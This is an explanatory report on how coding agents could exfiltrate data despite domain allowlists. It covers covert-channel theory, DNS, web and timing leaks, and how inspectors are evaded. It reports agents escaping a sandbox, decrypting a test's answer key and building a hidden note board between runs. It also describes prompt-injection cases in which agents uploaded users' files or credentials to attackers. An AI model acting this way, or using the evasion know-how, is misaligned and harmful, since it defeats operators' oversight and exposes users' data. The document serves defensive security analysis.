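# Data exfiltration by misaligned coding agents through allowed developer services

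## What a domain allowlist does and does not control

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code and uses tools with little step-by-step human direction. Companies usually run these agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The usual network limit is a domain allowlist, a rule that permits outbound connections only to named domains, such as github.com or registry.npmjs.org (the public registry of JavaScript packages). The allowlist is meant to prevent exfiltration, moving data out of an environment without authorization.

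The services on a typical allowlist accept uploads as well as downloads. For example, anyone can open a GitHub account and publish files that anyone else can read. An agent confined to a code host and a package registry may therefore still be able to leave data where an outsider can collect it. People who build and attack these systems disagree about how much the allowlist helps in that case, partly because they have different agents in mind.

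### Why not block everything

An agent fixing a bug usually starts by downloading and installing the project's dependencies from a registry. It may look up the documentation of an unfamiliar function. When it finishes, it pushes its changes to a code host for people to review. The language model often runs on the vendor's servers, in which case even an agent that downloads nothing needs one outbound connection.

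Domain allowlists can be long. *Agent internet access*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its Codex agent, describes a preset list of domains for source control, package management and other common dependencies, including Linux distributions and container registries. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in hardened environments, used a fixed list of 205 developer domains and blocked everything else.

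A total block suits some jobs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on the cluster-management software Kubernetes, typically gives sandboxes no external access and sends exceptions through an inspecting proxy and an approval step. Packages must then come from another source, such as a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and caches them. A total block is a serious limitation for ordinary development work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes coding agents without access to files, a command shell and the network as having limited usefulness. According to *Network egress control* (2026), by the consultancy Stride, an order to "restrict network access" produces either an agent that cannot function or an allowlist too broad to provide real protection.

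### What a filter can read at each layer

When the agent requests a package from a registry, the sandbox first uses the domain name system (DNS) to turn the registry's name into a numeric IP address. A filter at this stage can refuse to resolve names that are not on the allowlist. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes such a filter in Amazon's cloud, which filters DNS lookups by domain name only and does not filter other kinds of traffic. A program that already has the IP address makes no lookup, so the operator needs a second control.

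The next step is the connection, where the operating system handles only an address and a port number, as *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out. Installing a package and sending data to an attacker's server both appear as a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Lists of permitted addresses work poorly because outside services change their addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* calls for rules based on domain names.

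A filter can usually read the domain name from the first message of a session encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In that message, the client names the server it wants in a readable field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). AWS bases its network firewall's domain rules on this field and does not compare it with the IP address unless the operator adds a rule to do so. Because the client fills in the field itself, a careful operator checks it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents. Its proxy rejects a permitted name that resolves to an internal address or does not match the server name in the TLS session.

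The SNI field may not stay readable. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a newer TLS extension encrypts it as well, so filters that passively watch traffic lose their most widely used signal. One remedy the paper lists is an explicit proxy, a server that the client must ask, by hostname, to open each connection. Coding sandboxes often work this way already. Anthropic says the proxy built into Claude Code, its coding agent, allows or blocks connections based on the requested hostname and does not decrypt the traffic.

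The proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic to inspect more than the hostname. The agent's encrypted session ends at the proxy, which reads the request and opens a second session to the real server. GitHub's *SSL Bump*, which documents this option in the company's firewall for agents, explains that without decryption an operator can allow github.com but cannot limit the agent to one organization's repositories. Decryption lets the operator filter by full URL and, optionally, log the contents of requests.

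Decryption requires the sandbox to trust a certificate authority that the proxy creates. Anyone who obtains that authority's private key can impersonate any encrypted website to the sandbox for as long as the key is valid, which is at most a day. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate. GitHub lists "running untrusted code or AI agents" among the situations where decryption is not appropriate, which is surprising because the firewall's purpose is to contain agents.

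| Filter | What it can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| At name lookup | The domain requested | Anything about the connection that follows |
| At the connection, by address | IP address, port, amount and timing of traffic | Domain, account, content |
| At the connection, by server name | The same, plus the domain the client states | URL, account, content |
| Decrypting proxy | URL, type of request, headers and, if configured, content | Who will later read what the agent uploaded |

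### A domain is not an account

A January 2026 case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, shows why the missing information matters. Its allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because the product cannot function without calling Anthropic's servers. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) reported that the security firm PromptArmor found a way around the restriction. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account.

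The filter worked as designed. The proxy checked the destination, found an approved domain and passed the traffic. Anthropic ran the server at that domain, but the account that received the files belonged to someone else. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter, because it allows every function reachable through a permitted domain. The company's fix was a proxy that intercepts traffic to its own API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

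A filter that reads only domains also can't restrict which accounts are used on a code host. To allow only company accounts on github.com, a company needs a proxy that decrypts traffic and adds a header naming the permitted enterprise. GitHub's servers then reject credentials from accounts outside that enterprise. The company has to block SSH, another common way to push code, separately.

A domain allowlist can restrict uploads when a provider separates its services by hostname. GitHub lists several hosts that provide data but do not accept it, including the one that serves raw file contents. An operator who allows only those hosts lets the agent download from GitHub but not upload to it, though this does not work for an agent that needs to push code. Wildcards make an allowlist less restrictive. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that any Amazon customer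 can register a storage address under amazonaws.com. A rule that allows every name under that domain therefore also allows addresses an attacker has registered.

### Careless, hijacked and misaligned agents

An agent may send data out for different reasons, and how much the allowlist hinders it depends on the reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, distinguishes overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment. Here, "careless" covers both overeager behavior and honest mistakes, which differ little as causes of exfiltration.

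A careless agent puts data where it should not go while trying to do what the user asked. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent wanted to share a script for debugging and prepared to post it as a GitHub Gist, a page for sharing snippets of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Such cases have no receiver, meaning no person, program or other agent outside the boundary waiting to read the data, so the harm depends on whether a stranger happens to find it. The data is whatever the agent had at hand, which sometimes includes a password or key. People often make this mistake too. Docker cites a count by the security company GitGuardian of roughly 28.65 million new secrets pushed to public GitHub in 2025. That total covers all of public GitHub, so it shows how common the error is but is only weak evidence about agents in particular.

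Prompt injection is text planted by an outsider that makes an agent follow the outsider's instructions. An attacker who hijacks an agent this way has already prepared a destination for the data and may also supply the key to it, as in the Cowork case. The obvious targets are credentials and private files.

The model's own judgment is weak protection when an instruction looks legitimate. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came through the user, but it sought to send credentials to an outsider, as an ordinary injection would. An allowlist that left out the address would have blocked the transfer in all 24 runs.

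A misaligned agent pursues something its developer or user did not want, without an outside attacker steering it. Nobody has prepared an account for it, and nobody outside may be watching, so it has to find both a place to write and a reader, though the reader can be another agent. Houlamy and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI's incident of July 2026, in which agents used the shared credentials of a package mirror they were allowed to reach and built a message board for passing notes between runs. A domain allowlist could not have prevented this, because the notes went through a permitted service.

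A misaligned agent might also want to move something more sensitive than notes of that kind, such as credentials that give it access elsewhere. The scenario that worries safety researchers most is an agent copying out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Most coding agents could not attempt this, because their weights are stored on the vendor's servers and never enter the sandbox. An agent working inside an AI company's own research systems might be able to reach them more easily.

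Evidence for this third adversary has grown since March 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, meaning models pursuing goals of their own. In May Anthropic described Claude models that had escaped a sandbox to complete a task and decrypted the answer key of a test they were taking, and OpenAI's incident followed in July. It is debatable whether these agents had goals of their own, but no outsider was steering them, and their developers had not asked for the behavior.

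The three adversaries also differ in whose credentials they use to upload data, which matters because most services require an account for uploads. A careless agent uses the user's account, a hijacked agent can use the attacker's, and a misaligned agent has to use credentials it finds in its environment or obtain an account for itself. Anthropic's fix to Cowork therefore also limits misaligned agents. If every upload to the service must carry the session's own token, the data stays in the user's account, where an outside receiver cannot ordinarily read it.

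### How much there is to move

The data an agent might exfiltrate varies in size by a factor of billions. A GitHub access token is about 40 bytes, and a private key for logging in to a server is at most a few kilobytes. Half a million lines of source code, at 40 characters a line, come to 20 megabytes before compression, though a repository with a long history and many images can reach gigabytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte.

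| Payload | Rough size | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 40 bytes | 3 seconds | Effectively instant |
| Source code, 500,000 lines | 20 megabytes | 19 days | 2 seconds |
| Weights, one trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2,500 years | 22 hours |

The two speeds are illustrations. The faster one represents an ordinary office connection to a service that accepts uploads. The slower one represents a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed or authorized it to. At the slower speed, a token could be sent out almost at once, but the weights would take too long to be practical.

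However, the amount of data sent out of the sandbox is a poor guide to harm. If the token grants access to a private repository from outside the sandbox, whoever receives it can download the code over their own connection, and the 20 megabytes never pass through the sandbox's filter.

### Two views of the allowlist

Stride bases its case for allowlists on Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, which are dangerous only in combination. A coding agent has to read private code and can hardly avoid reading outside material, but an operator can block the outbound route in the infrastructure without having to recognize a malicious instruction. On this view, most attackers need their own server to collect stolen data, and a short list of reputable domains keeps the agent from reaching it. PromptArmor agrees that exfiltration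 is "likely to fail" when a hijacked agent cannot reach a domain the attacker controls. Neither firm supports this with a count of attacks, but the February exercise at Anthropic fits the pattern.

The opposing view is that an allowlist does little once it includes any public service that accepts writes. PromptArmor also argues this in the same article, noting that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm and that an injected instruction can lead an agent to upload data to a public GitHub repository. Docker warns its users that agents could use broad domains such as github.com for exfiltration, because its filter does not inspect content. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of the company's automated agent workflows, assumes that an agent will abuse legitimate channels and names issues, pull requests and comments as places where secrets could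 end up. GitHub therefore holds back the agent's writes until the agent has exited, and then checks them.

Filtering requests by type reduces the risk of exfiltration without eliminating it. OpenAI lets operators block the types normally used for uploading, but PromptArmor notes that some web forms accept submissions through ordinary read requests.

The two views can be reconciled for hijackers. An allowlist stops an attacker who relies on a private server, but not one who opens a free account on a permitted service, which takes little effort. If "most attackers" use their own servers today, that may be because many agents still run without an allowlist, and attackers could switch to permitted services as allowlists spread.

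The argument that an allowlist cuts off the attacker's server applies poorly to a misaligned agent, which never had such a server. *Sandboxing Coding Agents* (Holloran, 2026), a software developer's guide, advises keeping the list narrow because one package registry is a much smaller channel than all of GitHub. This is sensible, but a registry also accepts uploads, so the length of the list matters less than whether the agent can write to anything on it. A sandbox with no usable credentials and no way to create an account could leave a misaligned agent with very few ways to send data out, even if github.com is on the list. If the same sandbox contains a token with write access, the agent needs only someone outside to read what it uploads.

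## Covert-channel theory: what can be closed and what can only be slowed

The problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on dates from when many users shared one computer. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program must read the data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure it cannot pass any of it to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. With a sandboxed coding agent, the company running the agent is the customer, and whoever receives the leaked data takes the owner's place. Lampson's owner knew where to look for the data, but a misaligned agent may have nobody waiting to receive it.

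### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted leaks into three classes. Storage is anything the program can write and an outside program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce anyway. His example was the bill for the service, because the owner must get a copy. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how much the program slows down a shared machine.

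Later authors use "covert" more broadly and describe two main kinds of covert channel, storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value that another can read. In a timing channel, the timing of events carries the information.

A GitHub issue resembles Lampson's storage channels, since an outsider can read it later. It fits his class of legitimate channels better, because writing issues is part of the agent's job, just as sending a bill was part of the job of the program Lampson described. A gist also fits that class if the operator lets the agent create gists. The agent misuses these legitimate channels when it puts data there that its operator did not want outside. The timing of the agent's requests is a covert channel even in Lampson's strict sense, because nobody designed it to carry a message.

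An operator can defend a legitimate channel by controlling which account the agent uses, which repository it writes to and what the text contains. These controls don't affect a timing channel, which carries data in the timing of requests, so the content of every request can be harmless. Adding delay and noise works against timing channels but does little to stop an agent from leaking data in the text of a tracker issue, because delaying the issue doesn't change its text.

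Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program, which he considered quite impractical. His replacement, transitivity, allows calls to a program that is also confined, or that the customer trusts not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it. A public code host meets neither condition because its purpose is to show people files that others upload, so any allowlist that includes one breaks the transitivity rule. A package proxy satisfies the rule if the operator confines it as tightly as the sandbox or has good reason to trust it. Otherwise it may become a transitive path, a route to the internet through a permitted service.

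For legitimate channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines what goes into the channel. For a service's bill, the customer would work out the amount from published prices, much as companies do with purchase orders. He thought that even an unmasked bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits if its form were suitably restricted. Code cannot be restricted this way. A pull request may contain hundreds of lines that the agent chose, and a reviewer who approves them checks the content but doesn't determine it. GitHub's practice of holding an agent's writes for inspection is weaker than masking for the same reason, though a useful coding agent probably can't be brought much closer to masking.

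In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) concluded that there is little point in asking how programs might covertly release a user's data if the system cannot stop them from releasing it by ordinary means. The same reasoning applies to agents with write access. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* similarly argues that a malicious user with a high clearance does not need a covert channel to compromise secret data. Covert channels therefore matter mainly in sandboxes where the operator already controls ordinary uploads.

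### How an auditor looks for channels

Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), gave auditors a systematic way to search. The auditor lists every attribute of every resource that more than one process can use, then lists every operation the system offers, and marks which operations read or modify which attributes. Kemmerer demonstrated this on a toy system of processes and files. A small part of the matrix looks like this:

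| Attribute of a file | Write file | Read file | Lock file | Ask whether locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Modifies | Reads | | |
| Locked or unlocked | Reads | | Reads and modifies | Reads |

The first row is what Kemmerer calls an overt channel, which uses an object people normally treat as a container for data. Ordinary access permissions govern it. The second row is a possible covert storage channel. If one process can lock the file and another can check whether it is locked, the first can signal to the second even when the second has no permission to read the contents.

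The auditor then traces indirect effects. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of active users. Any operation that reads that record may reveal something about the passwords, so the auditor adds the indirect link to the matrix.

A storage channel requires that the sender and receiver have access to the same attribute, that the sender can change it, that the receiver can detect the change, and that they have some way to start communicating and keep events in order. A timing channel also requires the receiver to have a clock and the sender to be able to affect how long something takes. A lone misaligned agent can often meet the sender's conditions, but starting communication is harder because someone outside has to know there is something to read.

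Kemmerer did not promise that the method finds every channel, and an operator who tries it on a public code host is at a further disadvantage because they can read the provider's documentation but usually not its source code. Gligor reports a comparison that covered three internal variables in Xenix, a version of Unix. For one, an audit based on the reference manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that an automated analysis of the source code found. For another, it missed a third.

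### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the standard that a perfectly confined program would meet. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. Gligor states this for two processes, X and Y. Let w be a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y receives in response. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such w,

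Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Suppose X is the agent and Y is everyone outside the sandbox. The definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If outsiders could ever see a difference, the agent can send them information. A gist fails this test even if no one reads it until months later.

No useful coding agent can fully satisfy noninterference, the requirement that its actions not affect what others observe, because its job is to change what its colleagues see. Goguen and Meseguer's framework also covers policies that let two groups communicate through one named channel and forbid all other influence. For an agent, that channel might be pull requests to a single repository. Such a policy does not limit what the pull requests contain.

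A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs in the auditor's model. Goguen and Meseguer do not try to describe what users learn by other means. If the model leaves out when each output appears, a system can satisfy the definition and still have a timing channel.

### Channel capacity

Blocking every covert channel can take a lot of resources. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson proposed a less demanding alternative: limiting how much information the channels can carry. The usual measure is channel capacity, a concept from Claude Shannon's information theory. It is the highest rate, in bits per use or per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably, whatever the encoding.

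The binary symmetric channel is a simple example with noise. Each use sends a 0 or a 1, and noise flips it with probability p. The capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the entropy of the noise, measures how much uncertainty the flips create. With p = 0.11, its two terms are about 0.35 and 0.15, so H(p) is about 0.50 and the capacity is about half a bit per use. Corrupting one symbol in nine therefore halves the rate, and a 256-bit key would need about 512 uses instead of 256. The capacity falls to zero only at p = 0.5, when the received symbol is independent of the one sent.

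This is why noise usually slows a channel without closing it. Lampson had already observed that a program could signal through any nonzero effect on system performance, however small. Multicians, a site about the early operating system Multics, describes a demonstration in which one process passed typed text to another through their shared use of memory. When someone typed "trojan horse", the other process printed the same words a little later with a few stray X's. Noise does reduce a channel's bandwidth, as the formula shows, although the programmer behind the demonstration called it irrelevant. Suitable coding can still recover a message from a noisy channel.

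Dividing the size of the data by the capacity gives the shortest time in which a channel could carry it.

| Data | At 0.1 bit per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1 megabyte of code | 2.5 years | 93 days | 22 hours |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Limiting a channel's rate gives little protection to credentials. Gligor gives the example of a 64-bit encryption key that stays valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bit per second would leak it in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, which would make the leak take the whole session. An operator can also shorten the credential's life. If a 256-bit key expires after ten minutes, a channel of 0.1 bit per second can leak at most 60 bits of it before it expires.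 It is better still to keep the credential out of the sandbox, so that the agent cannot leak it.

Rate limits are more useful for protecting source code, but how much they help depends on the code. At 1 bit per second, leaking a megabyte would take far longer than most coding tasks last. The most valuable part of a codebase may be much smaller, however, and leaking four kilobytes would take only nine hours.

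Model weights are the easiest data to protect if a defender can confine an agent to slow channels, because they are so large. Ordinary uploads are fast enough to move them, though, so operators who worry about weights can also cap the total volume of outbound data.

These figures assume a single channel, and Gligor notes that the rates of parallel channels can add up. A thousand sandboxes that each leak 1 bit per second could together send out a megabyte in a little over two hours, so an operator who runs many agents has to set the limit for the whole fleet. At 100 bits per second each, the thousand sandboxes would still need two and a half years to move the terabyte of weights.

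### What the Orange Book tolerated

The US Department of Defense (1985) had to decide how much leakage to accept when it issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or the Orange Book, a standard for evaluating the security of computers that hold classified or sensitive data. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* describes a capacity above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. The department did not think it right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally printed it.

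Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, and systems should, where possible, be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The Department accepted slow channels because many were built deep into the design of shared computers. Slowing them further would often have slowed the machine for legitimate users too.

Gligor gives capacities for two channels in a secure version of Xenix running on an IBM personal computer. One, which depended on whether a system table was full, could carry about 48 bits per second. The other, which depended on whether a directory was empty, could carry about half a bit per second. By the guideline's standard, the first was too fast to accept without further thought, and the second was tolerable but worth logging.

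He also doubted that the same thresholds could suit every system. He argued that a system that processed 10,000 satellite images could tolerate a channel of 10,000 bits per second, because an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2 percent of them. For short-lived keys, even a tenth of a bit per second was too fast. Most coding sandboxes that hold a credential are closer to the case of short-lived keys. A channel at the guideline's acceptable limit of 1 bit per second would leak a 256-bit key in about four minutes.

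Logging is also limited because a sender can encrypt the data first, so a log may show that someone used a channel but not what they sent. Gligor considered logging impractical for some timing channels.

### The NRL Pump

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), addresses a timing leak between two computers. A computer with low security clearance sends messages to one with high clearance. Secret data must not flow back, but the sender needs acknowledgements to confirm that its messages arrived. A malicious program on the high side could signal to an accomplice on the low side by varying how quickly it acknowledges each message.

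The NRL Pump is a trusted device between the two computers. It stores each message from the low side in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay. It separately delivers the stored messages to the high side and collects the high side's acknowledgements. The Pump sets its average delay from a moving average of the high side's recent response times, which keeps the low side from sending faster than the high side can receive. Otherwise, the buffer would fill and the high side could control the timing directly.

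Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity of an ordinary protocol at 1/T bits per second, where T is the fixed time that one exchange takes. The Pump reduces the bound to 1/(nT), where n is the number of messages its buffer can hold. If an exchange takes 0.01 seconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the bound falls from 100 bits per second to 1. The Pump's bound rests partly on judgment, because a full analysis of the noisy channel was too complicated. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010), which Kang and Moskowitz co-wrote, models the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback.

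The Pump barely affects performance in normal use, because the low side would have to wait for the high side anyway. When the high side slows down, whether because of an attack or a busy machine, the Pump slows the low side too. Operators can reduce the leak further by accepting longer delays. Kang and Moskowitz suggest doubling the average delay when the buffer is 80 percent full and tripling it at 90 percent.

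A package proxy has a similar effect for an agent that only downloads software. The proxy serves packages it already holds without contacting the public registry, so nobody at the registry can see when the agent requested them. Other protection is needed against an agent that pushes code, because delaying an upload does not change its contents.

### What an inspector may be unable to detect

Once an operator inspects the contents of outbound requests as well as their destinations, a misaligned agent would have to make the data it exfiltrates look like ordinary work.

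Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden will pass on only messages he can read. Because he may also forge messages, the prisoners insist on a way to check who wrote each one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows in general terms that the prisoners can give up some of their protection against forgery and use that capacity for a hidden message, without changing the visible one. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

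The cryptographer Christian Cachin later gave a definition of undetectability that does not depend on any cipher. Let P be the probability distribution of normal messages and Q the distribution of messages with hidden content. The relative entropy between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no inspector can do better than guess, whatever computing power is available. If D is at most ε, an inspector who never raises a false alarm will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 93 percent.

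Repetition helps the inspector because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. A hundred messages at ε = 0.1 have a total of 10, which lowers the guaranteed chance of escaping notice to about 0.1 percent. A sender can safely repeat messages indefinitely only if they imitate normal traffic perfectly.

Both results assume that the sender and receiver share a secret that the inspector lacks. An attacker who hijacks an agent can include one in the injected instructions, but an operator who finds those instructions then has it too. A misaligned agent acting alone has no prearranged secret with anyone. If it invents a code, no outside reader will know it unless the agent publishes an explanation, which the inspector can also read. Later theory relaxes the requirement for a shared secret but still requires a receiver who knows where to look.

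Copies of the same model are the most plausible exception, because they might make the same choices without agreeing on them first. In OpenAI's July incident, agents in separate runs found a common place to leave notes. But an inspector who can run the model also has access to any convention that follows from the model alone. The vendor can inspect the model this way, but an outside company may not be able to do so as thoroughly.

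Cachin's guarantee also requires the sender to know exactly what normal messages look like. A language model can write a convincing commit message, but it may not know what this company's agents usually write, while the inspector may have months of logs. The inspector probably has only a rough idea of normal work too, because an agent's output changes with each task and each new model. So neither a lone agent nor the operator can be sure whether the agent's hidden messages would be detected.

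An inspector can also change messages, not just read them. During the Second World War, US postal censors replaced loose stamps, moved the hands of watches in the mail and reworded telegrams, in case these details carried a message. An operator could likewise have a separate program rewrite the text of an agent's issues before posting them. Rewriting code is harder because the result still has to work, and some of the agent's choices will survive in it.

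## Measurements of leaks through DNS, web requests and timing

Covert-channel theory gives an upper limit on how much data a channel can carry. How much can leave unnoticed also depends on what ordinary traffic looks like, and researchers have measured this for DNS lookups, web requests and packet timing. The main studies appeared between 2004 and 2013 and used traffic from people and ordinary programs, so applying their results to coding agents requires some inference.

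### DNS lookups

When a company's DNS resolver has not cached the answer to a lookup, it sends the full name to a name server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can then read any text that a program inside the company put in front of the domain.

A DNS tunnel is software that moves data this way. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (2013), Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues searched for tunnels in 230 billion lookups from networks in the United States and China. Ordinary software produces so many strange names that the researchers could not find tunnels by looking for those alone. On one day in 2011, computers at a US national laboratory made 76,523 lookups with at least 100 characters in front of the registered domain. Backup, music and antivirus programs sent long strings that looked random.

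The researchers instead put an upper limit on how much information each computer could have sent to each domain in a day. Their software compresses the names, the record types (the kind of answer requested) and the intervals between lookups for that day. Repetitive lookups shrink to almost nothing, unlike lookups that carry data. The compressed size is a safe upper limit because the original sequence can be rebuilt in full from the compressed data. When the researchers leaked files of known size through names, record types and timing, the estimates were 5 to 11 percent too high.

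An analyst then investigates any domain that exceeds a threshold, which each site can choose. In the three networks where the researchers could see individual computers, they set the threshold at 4 kilobytes per day for each computer and domain.

| Network | Days of data | Domains flagged in total | Confirmed tunnels | Domains flagged in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 1,212 | 362 | 0 | 2.0 |
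| National laboratory | 2,565 | 433 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer center | 1,642 | 38 | 0 | 0.15 |

One or two investigations a week is a light workload. A detector that only added up the lengths of each computer's DNS lookups raised 200 times as many alerts.

Most of the flagged domains belonged to harmless services or misconfigured programs. Staff set up the two tunnels to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots. The study confirmed another 57 tunnels in a much larger feed, drawn mostly from one US internet provider, using a threshold of 10 kilobytes. A censorship-evasion product accounted for 42 of them and a "Free WiFi" service for 10, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 5. The method clearly finds tunnels in real traffic, but these results are little evidence of how thieves use DNS.

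A threshold of 4 kilobytes a day protects source code well but credentials badly. An agent staying within it would need more than 13 years to leak 20 megabytes of code, but could leak about a hundred 40-byte access tokens in a single day. Lowering the threshold to 256 bytes would still allow six tokens a day and would increase the analysts' work about 50-fold.

The guarantee also covers only one computer sending to one domain, not data spread across several computers or domains. It ensures only that the software raises an alert, and an analyst may still mistake a tunnel for a harmless service that sends a lot of data through DNS.

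More recent work often trains classifiers to recognize tunnels. *Domainator* (2025), which tries to identify which malware is behind a tunnel, cites one earlier system that named the tunneling tool correctly more than 98.57 percent of the time and another that detected tunnels with 98 percent precision. It also says that such research "barely addresses real-world malware traffic". Scores like these can also mislead because tunnels are rare. The national laboratory averaged 28 million lookups a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged one lookup in a million would have raised 28 false alarms a day.

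*From Graphs to Gates* (2025), which presents a lightweight real-time detector, lists previously unseen tunneling tools among the field's unsolved problems. This matters because a coding agent could write its own tunnel. The compression method's bound would still hold, since the method does not need to recognize the tool. The 2013 study is therefore probably more useful here than newer classifiers that score well on known tools.

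### Web requests

Borders and Prakash (2009) had already applied a similar idea to web browsing in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*. Borders's patent application on the method, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (2009), gives the details.

The software predicts each request from the rules of the web protocol, the user's earlier requests and the pages that servers have sent back. It then counts only the difference between the predicted request and the real one. Every request includes the browser's version, for example, so the software counts that text only once. When a user clicks a link, the address came from the page, so the request reveals only which link the user chose. If the page has 64 links, that choice carries 6 bits. The software adds 2 bits to record which group of links it came from, for a total of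 one byte, even if the address is 100 characters long.

The software counts text that a user types into a form, and it counts an unexpected form submission in full. It also adds at least 6 bits per request for timing.

Borders tested this on 507,505 requests from a month of browsing by ten volunteers. The average request was 980 bytes. Discarding the standard parts of each request reduced the average to 243 bytes, the general-purpose compression program gzip reduced it to 132, and the new method reduced it to 15.8. On average, an inspector had to account for 1.48 percent of each request's original data.

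This makes moderate leaks much easier to see. Borders inserted a 100-kilobyte leak into one day's traffic, in short bursts that resembled browsing. The leak was barely noticeable in a graph of the raw traffic but stood out clearly after the software had removed the predictable part. He estimated that a leak that could hide in a week of raw traffic would have to be spread over a year to stay hidden from the new measurement.

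Small leaks remain hard to find because the unexplained data in the experiment averages about 27 kilobytes per volunteer per day, enough to hold more than 600 access tokens. Most requests with a familiar address had only a few bytes of unexplained data, but many others had a few hundred.

The size of the unexplained part depends on how well the inspector can model the program that sends the requests. *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (Borders and Prakash, 2008) described an earlier version of the method, which read the links on a page but did not run the page's scripts. It left 37,218 bytes unexplained in a half-hour web-mail session. The later version ran the scripts, so it could predict the addresses they generated, and it left 3,964 bytes unexplained for the web-mail session.

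The method cannot measure encrypted traffic unless a gateway decrypts it. Borders also left the contents of web-mail requests out of the month-long test to protect the volunteers' privacy, which removed a large source of free text. He expected e-mail to be harder than browsing because people write most of it themselves. The prototype handled only 1.7 megabits per second, so he recommended it mainly for investigating leaks after the fact.

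The usual commercial alternative, data loss prevention, searches outgoing traffic for known secrets such as credit card numbers. Borders and Prakash considered it effective against accidental leaks but fundamentally unable to detect encrypted ones. It would therefore be better at catching a careless agent that pastes a key into a public page than a misaligned agent that disguises the key first.

They also anticipated the problem with domain allowlists, writing that destination filters "reduce but do not eliminate information leaks". They gave Wikipedia as an example of a permitted site that accepts posts.

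### Packet timing

In *IP Covert Timing Channels*, Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004) measured a timing channel between computers at Purdue and Georgetown universities. It carried 16.67 bits per second, well above the 1 bit per second that was acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book, and delivered nearly 98 percent of characters correctly without error correction. After overhead, the rate was about 1.85 characters per second. At that rate, a 40-character token would take 22 seconds to send, and 20 megabytes of source code would take about four months.

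Ordinary network congestion can disrupt such a channel. In a separate test at a slower setting, it reduced the share of correct characters from 100 percent to 82 percent.

Cabuk and colleagues tried to detect the channel by its regularity, because the gaps between its packets clustered around a few values. Their better test examined 2,000 packets at a time and caught the simplest version of the channel every time. At most settings it also wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary flows, but the researchers tested only ten flows of each type, too few for a reliable estimate. When ordinary traffic replaced half of the channel's packets, the test missed at least 87 percent of cases, although the replacement also halved the channel's speed.

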